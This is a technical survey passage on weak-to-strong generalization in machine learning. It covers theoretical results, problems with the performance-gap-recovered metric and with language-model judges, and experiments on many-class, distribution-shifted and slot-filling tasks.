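The theory of weak-to-strong generalization began with outputs simpler than open-ended text. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, ask how bad a supervisor can be while its student still succeeds. In their model, each example is a long list of random features, and the correct label is the sign of one hidden feature. That feature is one of a few that vary much more than the rest. The student's and supervisor's features both include it, but it stands out more in the student's, which represents better pretraining.

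The supervisor trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $m = n^u$ new examples for the student. Each model learns the smallest weights that fit all its training labels exactly. The student could represent the supervisor perfectly, so the setup does not rule out imitation.

As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%, yet the student's accuracy can approach 100%. Each weak label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but across many labels that slight tilt keeps pointing in the true direction, while the supervisor's mistakes lie mostly along features that the student's training suppresses. If $S$ is the strength of the true signal in the trained student and $N$ the strength of everything else, then

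$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{S}{N}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Under the model's assumptions, the ratio grows without limit or shrinks to zero depending on the number of weak labels. The student succeeds if

$$u > (q_w + r_w) - \min\{1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\}$$

and ends up guessing if $u$ is below that value. Here the student has $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ are prominent and together hold a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variation, and $q_w$ and $r_w$ are the supervisor's versions of $q$ and $r$. The sum $q_w + r_w$ is larger when the signal is fainter in the supervisor's features, so a poorer supervisor has to supply more labels. Its advantage over guessing must also be well above $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about one percentage point for 10,000 labels, because smaller advantages are indistinguishable from luck.

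More weak labels help only up to a point. The theorem includes an upper limit on their number, and Wu and Sahai expect students trained by gradient descent to imitate the supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features. In simulations with $n = 50$, the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels, but gradually rather than in a sudden jump. The positive result also depends on the setting, since Somerstep and colleagues prove in a different theoretical model that naive fine-tuning tends to fail.

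The extension to multi-label tasks, where several labels can be true of the same input, is fairly direct. With $c$ labels, the student learns $c$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, each with its own hidden feature. The student must now get every label right on a new example, which is much stricter than getting one right. The conditions for success are still the same, because each classifier fails so rarely that even the sum of the $c$ failure probabilities goes to zero. The theorem requires all $c$ hidden features to be prominent for both models, so it does not cover a supervisor that can't predict one of the labels at all.

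Multi-class tasks are harder to analyse because the options compete, with the student scoring each one and picking the highest. Wu and Sahai reduce this to comparisons between pairs, since the student picks the right option if it scores higher than each of the others. For options $i$ and $j$, they look at the signal and noise in the difference between the two scores. Wherever multi-label training succeeds, the signal in each of these differences outgrows the noise, so the student picks the right option.

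That argument assumes that the supervisor gives a separate yes or no for every option. If it names only its best option, the mathematics is much more complicated, and Wu and Sahai expect the result to carry over but don't prove it. The form of the label can matter more than its accuracy. With 1,000 examples and 100 classes, naming one class per example gives each class only about ten positive examples. In the multi-label version of the model, each class is positive about half the time, so it gets about 500 positive examples. In some settings, the student would fail with correct single-option labels but succeed with the same number of weak multi-labels. This supports passing on the supervisor's view of every option where possible. That is easy for an exam question with four answers, but impossible when the options include every explanation somebody might write.

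### Gain and disagreement

Another line of theory ties the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For student probabilities $s_1,\dots,s_c$ and supervisor probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_c$ over the same $c$ options, it is

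$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) = \sum_{i=1}^{c} s_i\log\frac{s_i}{w_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. Let $g$ be the true probabilities and $\mathrm{CE}$ the ordinary loss. Averaged over inputs, and up to an error that careful training can make as small as desired,

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,s) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE}(g,w) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

The student's loss is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. This follows from geometry if we picture everything the student can represent as a solid shape with no dents, with the truth somewhere inside it and the supervisor outside. Training picks the point in the shape nearest the supervisor, and that point is always closer to the truth than the supervisor is. If the supervisor is already inside the shape, the student copies it and gains nothing.

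The proof works for two or more classes, but it needs two assumptions. The first, realizability, is that the student can use its pretrained features to express the correct probabilities exactly. The second, convexity, is that if the student can represent two sets of predictions, it can also represent any average of them. An ordinary final layer that turns scores into probabilities breaks the second assumption.

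Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted mixture of $h$ final layers on top of fixed features. The inequality then holds up to an error term proportional to $\sqrt{c/h}$, which grows with the number of classes, $c$. With 100 final layers, $\sqrt{c/h}$ is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for 1,000. On simulated data, gain and disagreement matched closely for 2, 10 and 50 classes and more loosely for 100. On most real datasets, adding final layers brought gain and disagreement closer together. The exception was ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes, where Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that the number of classes outweighed the effect of adding layers.

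On the real datasets the disagreement was larger than the gain, which violates the inequality. A likely reason is that realizability failed, since even students trained on correct labels had a noticeable loss. The guarantee also applies to loss, not accuracy. If the supervisor gives the right option a 10% chance and the student gives it 40%, the loss on that item is 2.3 for the supervisor and 0.9 for the student, but the student still answers wrongly if it gives another option 60%.

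### Forward and reverse KL

The theorem's inequality requires an unusual training objective, the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$. Naive fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, up to a constant. The two divergences penalise departures from the supervisor differently.

Say the supervisor assigns probabilities of 50% to alpha decay, 30% to beta, 15% to gamma and 5% to zeta, and the student assigns 97% to alpha and 1% to each of the others. The forward divergence is 1.18, because it heavily penalises the student for giving very low probability to options that the supervisor rates much higher. The reverse divergence is 0.57, because it mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to options that the supervisor rates low. The student can therefore put nearly all its probability on the supervisor's top option with a smaller penalty.

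Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that this suits weak supervision. The small probabilities that a strong teacher gives to less likely classes are informative (a cat image looks more like a tiger than like a dog), but those from a weak teacher may be noise. Yao, Yang and colleagues also independently prove the same inequality for any fixed number of classes, again assuming realizability and convexity.

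Their experiments had only two classes, though, because the students judged which of two chatbot replies was more harmless or more helpful. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset. With the larger Qwen2.5 models the advantage was small, for example 96.5% against 96.4% when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one. These experiments hardly test the case for reverse KL, because it depends on what happens to the less likely options, and with two classes there is only one less likely option.

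Committing to the supervisor's leading option is also risky, because that option may be wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues swapped the two replies' probabilities in a share of the weak labels. With 30% swapped, the student in one pairing reached 90.0% with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With 50% swapped, reverse KL fell to 45.4% and forward KL to 54.0%. These were single runs, and another pairing showed the opposite order at 50%. The risk is still clear in the earlier example, where an objective that favours the leading option would favour the wrong answer that attracts 45% of the labels.

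A student also can't improve much on its supervisor if the two agree almost everywhere. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore advises against training for too long. It gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification, and traces the limits on the student's performance to the weak model and the training objective.

### Pretraining and feature elicitation

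The results so far assume that the student already has useful features. Two papers from 2026 examine how pretraining makes weak supervision work, both in models that output a single number.

To explain why early copies of Pythia and OLMo failed to beat their supervisor, Yao and colleagues analyse a student that has to find one hidden direction among a great many features. They choose a target that is hard to learn from scratch, and show that a student starting from a random direction fails even with correct labels. Pretraining is represented as a better starting point. Close enough to the truth $v$, the average training signal from weak labels satisfies

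$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(x),\, x - v\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\|x-v\|^2 - \phi\|x-v\|,$$

where $x$ is the student's current direction, $\mu$ measures the pull towards the truth and $\phi$ bounds the supervisor's bias. The right-hand side is positive as long as the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth, so training keeps improving it until about that distance and then stalls. The proof guarantees this only within a few degrees of the truth, but in simulations it held up to about 50 degrees away.

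Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a reward model and let the student's features change during training. The true reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each task's feature to a small group of directions, but has not identified the right one. The supervisor is a smaller network that specialises in one task. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the right direction for that task from the supervisor's outputs, and that the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the group, not on the total number of features.

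The student also keeps its features for other tasks, provided that those tasks have more of its neurons. Standard fine-tuning on the true reward for the target task can damage those features when the tasks are similar. This doesn't show that weak labels are generally safer than correct ones, because the two procedures also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels. The weak-to-strong student trains mostly on examples from the relevant task, while standard fine-tuning samples from the whole input distribution.

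### Which assumptions fail for free text?

None of these theorems covers a student that writes.

| Result | What the student outputs | What training changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | One or more yes-or-no answers | A linear layer on fixed features | Simulated data |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Probabilities over a fixed list | A mixture of final layers | Simulated data, text classification, images |
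| Yao, Yang and colleagues | Probabilities over a fixed list | A final layer, in the theorem | Pairs of replies |
| Yao and colleagues | One number | One direction among the features | Simulated data, pairs of replies |
| Awano and Suzuki | One reward score | The first layer of a small network | Simulated data |

One way to apply the classification results to text is to treat every possible answer as a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ answers of 50 tokens. An error term that grows with $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the number of classes, is then too large to be useful. Wu and Sahai's result also requires fewer classes than training examples, but almost every written answer would be the only example of its class.

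Treating each token as a separate classification avoids having so many possible answers, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee good predictions when the student writes its own text. The inequality relating gain to disagreement is an average over the inputs used in training, and for text those inputs include the supervisor's words so far. Once trained, the student continues from its own words, and an early mistake can take it further from anything it saw in training.

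The reverse objective also requires more information from the supervisor. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ over whole answers requires the probability that the supervisor would have written each of the student's answers. A small language model can calculate this probability, but a human supervisor can't, and a file of finished weak answers doesn't include it.

Realizability looks doubtful too. It failed on ordinary classification datasets, and it would be a much stronger assumption for a proof or program beyond anything in the pretraining data. Most of these results also assume fixed features, which full fine-tuning changes.

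Finally, every result depends on having a correct label or score to measure the student against. Two good explanations of alpha decay, for example, may share few words. If token loss is measured against one of them, a student that writes the other could score worse than its supervisor even though its answer is better.

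## How can success be measured when many answers are acceptable?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) assumes that graders have a correct answer to compare against, that a single score captures how good an answer is, and that the ceiling model comes close to the best the strong model can do. These assumptions hold fairly well for a yes-or-no science question, but none of them holds for a request to explain why alpha decay is the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay.

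With no answer key, a person or another model has to judge each explanation. A single score has to combine accuracy, completeness and clarity, and two reasonable judges might weigh these differently enough to reverse a ranking. The ceiling model also needs good explanations to train on. If hurried crowd workers write them, the model learns to imitate their flaws, and its explanations could be worse than those it would have written if simply prompted without that training.

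The ceiling can be too low even when answers are easy to check. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) trained Llama2-70b on competition mathematics with help from weaker models. On the two hardest of five difficulty levels, their best students beat the ceiling model, which was trained on correct solutions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, contains a similar result for two-answer tasks, averaged over 12 model pairs and 15 datasets. The untuned student scored 75.1%, the supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. The supervisor was right on some questions that the ceiling model got wrong, and the trained student answered 42.2% of those correctly. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a ceiling of 89.2%, which counts what either model knows. On these averages, PGR is 0.46 with the usual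 ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. (The 42.2% may overstate what the student learned from its supervisor, because a second ceiling model, trained with a different random seed, would presumably also get some of those questions right.)

### The untuned strong baseline

Suppose, as before, that the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, and that the strong model scored 75 before any training. PGR is still 0.5, but training has lowered the strong model's score by five points.

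For this reason, Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. They fault the original paper for leaving out this comparison. The criticism is mostly fair, because although Burns and colleagues reported untuned scores for some tasks, PGR does not use them.

One solution is to change the floor. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. Their measure, supervision gap recovered, starts from the untuned model:

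$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy data} - \text{untuned}}{\text{trained on hard data} - \text{untuned}}$$

They chose this floor because an untuned strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. For the weakly trained student and the ceiling model in the example, the same formula gives $(70-75)/(80-75) = -1$, which describes what happened much better than 0.5.

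*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses another baseline, the strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels. Its "outperforming ratio" is that model's excess error divided by the weak-to-strong student's. A ratio below 1 means that skipping the weak labels would have given better results with fewer resources. This comparison has practical relevance in most of these experiments, because the supervisor usually learned from correct labels that the strong model could have used directly.

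Defenders of the usual comparison can reply that an untuned model may perform below its ability. A model fresh from pretraining might follow a question with more questions. Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most of their smaller models. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems. Given four solutions by an 8-billion-parameter chat model, it answered 8.6% of the questions correctly, while the chat model itself got 11.8%. The larger model is unlikely to be less capable, so 8.6% probably underestimates its ability, and a student that scores higher may only have learned to answer in the expected way.

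The right baseline is therefore a well-prompted strong model, and the choice of prompt matters a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b four solutions written by the much smaller Gemma-2b. It scored 56.5% with these and 64.1% with four more carefully selected solutions. When they naively fine-tuned it on all of Gemma's solutions instead, it scored 29.0%. Gemma scored 25.2%, so this counts as weak-to-strong generalization with a PGR of about 8%, but the score was only about half of what Llama2-70b achieved with four weak solutions in its prompt.

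A prompted baseline can also be too strong. If researchers choose the prompt by checking it against correct answers, the baseline gets help that the student didn't have. Burns and colleagues also suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from test material in the pretraining data. But an unprompted baseline is too easy to beat when the goal is a style. In the pirate experiment, Somerstep and colleagues never told untuned GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, though one line of instruction would probably have been enough to make it do so.

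Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) build this concern into their definition of the problem in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. A successful method should reach the target given enough data, and neither the weak labels nor the strong model should be enough to reach it alone. By that standard, a task the strong model can do from a prompt is a poor test of weak supervision.

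### Small gaps make PGR unstable

If the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling model 74, each point the student gains or loses moves PGR by 0.25. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can easily be a point apart. The supervisor and ceiling scores are uncertain too. A student at 72 has a PGR of 0.5, but it would be 0.33 if the supervisor had scored 71, or 0.67 if the ceiling model had scored 73.

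Cui and colleagues report a student accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points and a PGR of 0.42 ± 0.04 on a text classification task where the gap was about 21 points. With a four-point gap, the same variation in accuracy would have moved PGR by more than 0.2 in either direction.

Yang and colleagues had a case like this on the MATH test. Gemma-2b scored 11.6%, and the student naively trained on its solutions scored 10.0%, for a PGR of −26%. The test has 500 problems, so the difference is eight problems, roughly what chance alone could produce. They conclude that differences in PGR between supervisors are not very informative and rely on accuracy instead.

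PGR fails if the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. With a supervisor at 60, a ceiling at 58 and a student at 56, the student gets a PGR of 2 despite scoring lowest of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases.

Raising the floor to the untuned model's score makes the instability worse, because it usually narrows the gap. In the example with scores of 60, 75 and 80, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. It's safer to report the difference from the untuned model in plain points.

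### Substitutes for accuracy

*Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, divides the ways to evaluate text into metrics that don't use a model, metrics that do, language-model judges and human evaluation. The appropriate method depends on how much acceptable answers can differ.

Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference. It suits a chess move or the final number in a calculation. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the answer that is in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that is in the answer):

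$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a student fills one of two slots correctly and the other wrongly, precision, recall and F1 are all one half. That score is sensible for slots, but when F1 is computed from the words two sentences share, it can rank a false answer above a correct one. With the reference "skin stops alpha particles", the correct answer "alpha particles cannot pass through skin" gets an F1 of 0.60, and the false answer "nothing stops alpha particles" gets 0.75.

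For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. It can rank students differently from ordinary accuracy. On GSM8K, one of Yang and colleagues' students scored 60.1% and another scored 56.0% when each gave its single most likely solution. With ten attempts each, the first scored 80.1% and the second 85.1%, because the second produced more varied solutions. That variety is useful if somebody can pick out the right solution, but a weak supervisor may be unable to.

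A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the student's answer to an opponent's. It depends heavily on the opponent, so a student can beat the weak supervisor 90% of the time and still lose to the untuned model. It also ignores margins, so a student that is slightly better on every question has a 100% win rate.

With a rubric, the judge scores each answer against stated criteria, say from 1 to 10. Calculating PGR from such scores assumes that going from 4 to 5 is worth as much as going from 8 to 9. Averaging the criteria can also hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose training takes a model's content score from 8 to 6 and its style score from 2 to 8. The average rises from 5 to 7, although the model now makes more mistakes. To avoid this, Somerstep and colleagues keep the two scores separate and use the untuned model as the reference for content. Each score is the average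 of ten ratings by GPT-4o, which reduces random variation but not any bias that all ten ratings share.

### Language models as judges

Goel and colleagues tested whether judge models favor models that resemble them. From MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they took 8,707 questions that also make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question with and without the options. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

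The multiple-choice answers served to measure how similar each model was to each judge. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that the two pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the same probability for two unrelated models that are equally accurate. The similarity score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, if two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, their $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, $\kappa$ is about 0.28, so they share more mistakes than chance would explain.

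The correlation between similarity and the judges' marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Similar models also tend to be similarly accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges were marking free text.

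In a weak-to-strong experiment, this bias could work in either direction. A student trained on a weak model's text may come to answer less like the judge and lose marks for that as well as for real errors. For instance, when GPT-4o judges an untuned GPT-3.5 against a copy trained on Falcon's answers, some of the untuned model's lead on content might come from its resemblance to the judge. Using a judge from another developer would only partly solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes.

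Similarity also affects training. In one set of weak-to-strong experiments, students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

Length and formatting are also problems, because a student learns both from its weak labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie and calculated how much more often they preferred one kind than the other.

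| Judge | Preference for formatted text over plain prose | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A score of 0.76 could mean, for example, that the judge chose the formatted version 88% of the time and the plain one 12%. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with scores of at most 0.04. The longer answers were padded to nearly three times the original length, and the judges clearly differ in how they respond to padding. All five judges are models from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of image-and-text tasks also favor the longer of two equivalent answers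 and their own outputs.

Better prompting helps model judges somewhat. Soumik had them score several criteria and reason step by step, repeated each comparison with the answers swapped, and counted a tie if the two verdicts differed. The best judge under this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human verdicts on 71% of 400 comparisons. A judge with that level of agreement may not correctly rank two students that differ by only a few points.

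### A checklist for open-ended experiments

A convincing experiment should include these comparisons:

- The student against its supervisor and the ceiling model, in raw scores and over several training runs.
- The student against the untuned strong model with several good prompts, including one that shows it a few weak answers.
- The student against the strong model trained on whatever correct answers the supervisor learned from.
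- Content and style before and after training, scored separately.
- Answers of similar length and with the same formatting.
- The judge's verdicts against those of a judge from another model family, and against human verdicts on a sample.

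## Does it hold for many classes, several labels and short structured outputs?

Weak-to-strong generalization works about as well with a thousand classes as with two, as long as the weak supervisor labels the kind of data it was trained on. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on tasks where each text has several labels. Students that write short structured outputs gain much less over a single supervisor than students that answer yes or no, and some gain nothing.

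### A thousand classes

The clearest many-class test uses ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, where a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the weak supervisor for two stronger image models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8. Both students were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. Burns and colleagues froze each student, trained only a linear layer on top using 40,000 pictures with AlexNet's labels, and tested the result on another 10,000. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes the same pairings.

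| Experiment | Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Burns and colleagues | ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |
| *Distribution Shifts* | ResNet-50 | 56.3% | about 62% | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| *Distribution Shifts* | ViT-B/8 | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

These PGRs are similar to those of naive fine-tuning on the two-answer language tasks. The two teams' results for the same pair of models differ by one to three points of accuracy, which different training settings could easily explain. With the ResNet-50, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is so narrow that about one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.16.

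The confidence loss helped here too, raising the ViT-B/8's PGR from 0.61 to 0.68. The loss can therefore work with many classes, at least when they form a fixed list.

AlexNet is only weak by comparison, though. Its 55% accuracy is more than 500 times the rate of guessing, while a supervisor that gets 70% of two-answer questions right is not far above chance. Training also changed only one layer of the students, which limited how much they could copy AlexNet's mistakes.

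### Unfamiliar data

AlexNet's labels were much less useful for pictures unlike those it had trained on. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with 19 types of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise. For each type, the experimenters behind *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trained a student on AlexNet's labels for damaged pictures and tested it on other pictures with the same damage. These are some of the results for the ResNet-50:

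| Damage | AlexNet's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| Altered colour saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 0.10 |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −0.01 |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −0.09 |

The paper reports that the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types, a count that averages two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative on 6 types with the standard AlexNet and on 14 with copies that had a retrained final layer.

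Most of these losses were tiny. With Gaussian noise, for example, the student stayed at AlexNet's 5%. The lack of improvement is surprising, because a student that can reach 40% with correct labels should have gained a lot if AlexNet's errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. The right class would then have been about 50 times as common as any wrong one. AlexNet probably gave the same few labels to many different noisy pictures, and having many classes doesn't protect the student from errors of that kind.

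Three datasets with natural changes in the data support the same conclusion. In iWildCam, the supervisor learned to identify animals at some camera locations and labelled pictures from others. In Camelyon17, the change was from one set of hospitals to another, and in FMoW, a collection of satellite images, it was from one period to a later one. Naive fine-tuning produced PGRs of 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. Camelyon17 has only two classes (tumour or no tumour), while FMoW has 62 and iWildCam about 180, so the number of classes can't be the main reason for the poor results. Part of the reason may be a very high ceiling. On iWildCam, the ceiling was 95%, against 44% for the supervisor, probably in part because the ceiling model trained on correctly labelled pictures from the same cameras that appeared in the test. The student had no prior knowledge of those cameras for the weak labels to bring out.

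The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first trains on the pictures that all the supervisors label the same way. It then trains on all the pictures while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, this raised the average PGR on the three datasets from 0.02 to 0.16. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no correct labels to check them against.

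Text classification with a handful of classes gave positive but less informative results. On Amazon reviews, where models predict a rating from one to five stars, naive PGR was 0.31 for one pair of models and 0.53 for another on reviews like those in the training data. The gaps to be recovered were less than two points, so the students gained only 0.5 and 0.9 points. In a medical test, a small model that had been trained on Indian exam questions labelled American ones. It got 25.7% right, about the same as guessing among four options. A 70-billion-parameter student reached 27.6% with these labels and 36.4% with correct ones.

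### Several labels at once

A moderator may want to know whether a message is insulting, threatening, sexual or several of these. No one seems to have published a direct test of weak-to-strong training on text that can have several labels at once. Wu and Sahai prove that weak-to-strong training can work for simple linear classifiers, but they tested their theory only on simulated data.

Some experiments only resemble multi-label tests. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* turns a question with four options into four question-option pairs, each labeled right or wrong. But exactly one of the four is right, and the student judges each pair separately. In a real multi-label task, the number of true labels varies and the labels are related. For example, a threatening message is also more likely to be insulting.

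Rare labels could cause a problem that two balanced classes don't. If 2% of messages are threats, a supervisor that never uses the label "threat" is right about that label for 98% of messages. A student trained on the supervisor's labels would probably learn never to use it either, and a score averaged over all labels would hardly show the loss.

Safety is an area where one might expect such tests. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, set out to go beyond binary classification, but two of their three tasks are binary:

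- The safety task is to decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe or unsafe. With GPT-2 small as the supervisor and GPT-2 medium as the student, accuracy went from 72.5% to 75.0%, against a ceiling of 86.3% (a PGR of 0.18).
- The legal task is to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question.
- In the toxicity task, the model continues a given piece of text, and an automatic tool rates how toxic the continuation is.

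Only the toxicity task involves writing. Average toxicity fell from 0.259 for the supervisor to 0.222 for the student, and the ceiling model reached 0.200. Ye, Xiao and Hui print a PGR of 0.373, but these scores give 0.63. (The printed figure is the share of the gap that remained.)

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of writing quality, because the toxicity score ignores whether a continuation makes sense. A model that wrote only harmless nonsense would do very well on this test. For a prompt about why older users get sick in virtual reality, the student's continuation included "i will be a new york city, i am a black knight". It still counted as an improvement because its toxicity was 0.455, compared with 0.505 for the supervisor's.

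### Filling in slots

Cui and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on a two-answer task and a short writing task, so their paper is one of the most direct comparisons of the two. The two-answer task was SciQ, converted in the usual way. The writing task was slot filling on SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant. The model reads a request and a list of 55 slot types, such as "time", "person" and "song_name", then writes out the slots that occur in the request, with their values. If a user asks for a reminder of a business meeting at "3 and 45 pm", the model should write only the slot "time" with that value.

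Slot filling is partly a multi-label task, since any number of the 55 types can occur in one request. But Cui and colleagues score the output as a whole, so their results don't show whether students learned to choose the right types or to copy the right values. The score is a form of F1 that gives partial credit for nearly correct values.

The same five small models, with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, were the supervisors in both tasks. The table gives the PGR for each supervisor on its own, averaged over three training runs.

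| Supervisor | SciQ, naive | SciQ, confidence loss | Slots, naive | Slots, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| TinyLlama | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

On SciQ, every naively trained student beat its supervisor, by 9 to 11 points of accuracy. On slot filling, three of the five did, by 2 to 4 points of F1. With naive training, the average PGR was 0.52 on SciQ and 0.19 on slot filling. TinyLlama's reported PGR of zero on slot filling may be a misprint, because the printed scores of 0.667 for the student and 0.676 for the supervisor give a PGR of about −0.13.

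The confidence loss improved results with all five supervisors on SciQ but lowered them with four of the five on slot filling. The drops may reflect the weakness described earlier, where a student that prefers its own word, say "time", must still learn to continue from the supervisor's "date". But most of the drops were no larger than the variation between runs. The one apparent gain on slot filling, with OPT-1.3B, was over naive runs that varied by about six points of F1, so a single bad run could explain it.

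Does writing the answer cause the lower PGR? The comparison has several other differences:

- The student was Qwen-7B on SciQ and Llama-2-7B on slot filling, where it did better than Qwen.
- The student had weak labels for 5,000 examples on SciQ and only 2,000 on slot filling.
- The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 17 to 21 points on SciQ and only 7 to 10 on slot filling, so the same variation between runs has two or three times the effect on PGR.

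Cui and colleagues also converted CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions, to two answers in the same way as SciQ. With Qwen-7B as the student, naive PGR was 0.08, 0.22 and 0.16 for the three supervisors, no better than on slot filling. The gaps were about 20 points wide, so chance probably doesn't explain the low PGR. The choice of two-answer task appears to matter as much as the change from choosing to writing. If CosmosQA had been used instead of SciQ, the comparison would have suggested that writing makes no difference. The confidence loss did help with two of the three supervisors on CosmosQA, but made almost no difference with the third.

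### What the supervisor's confidence adds

Cui and colleagues used soft weak labels for slot filling. They gave each target token a probability equal to the supervisor's confidence in it and divided the rest among the other tokens according to the student's own predictions.

An ablation with five simultaneous supervisors tested whether the student benefits from seeing the supervisors' probabilities as well as their answers. When the student was trained on the written answers alone, as hard labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was −0.15, meaning it did slightly worse than the average supervisor. Adding the supervisors' confidence in each target token raised PGR to 0.45, and distributing the remaining probability among the other tokens raised it to 0.67. PGR varied by 0.2 to 0.3 between runs, so the gain from 0.45 to 0.67 is uncertain, but the overall rise from −0.15 to 0.67 is too large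 for that variation to explain.

Soft labels probably help because they change the student less where the supervisor is unsure. If the supervisor gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60%, a hard label trains the student towards 100%, while a soft label trains it towards 60% and leaves the other 40% split among the alternatives in the student's original proportions.

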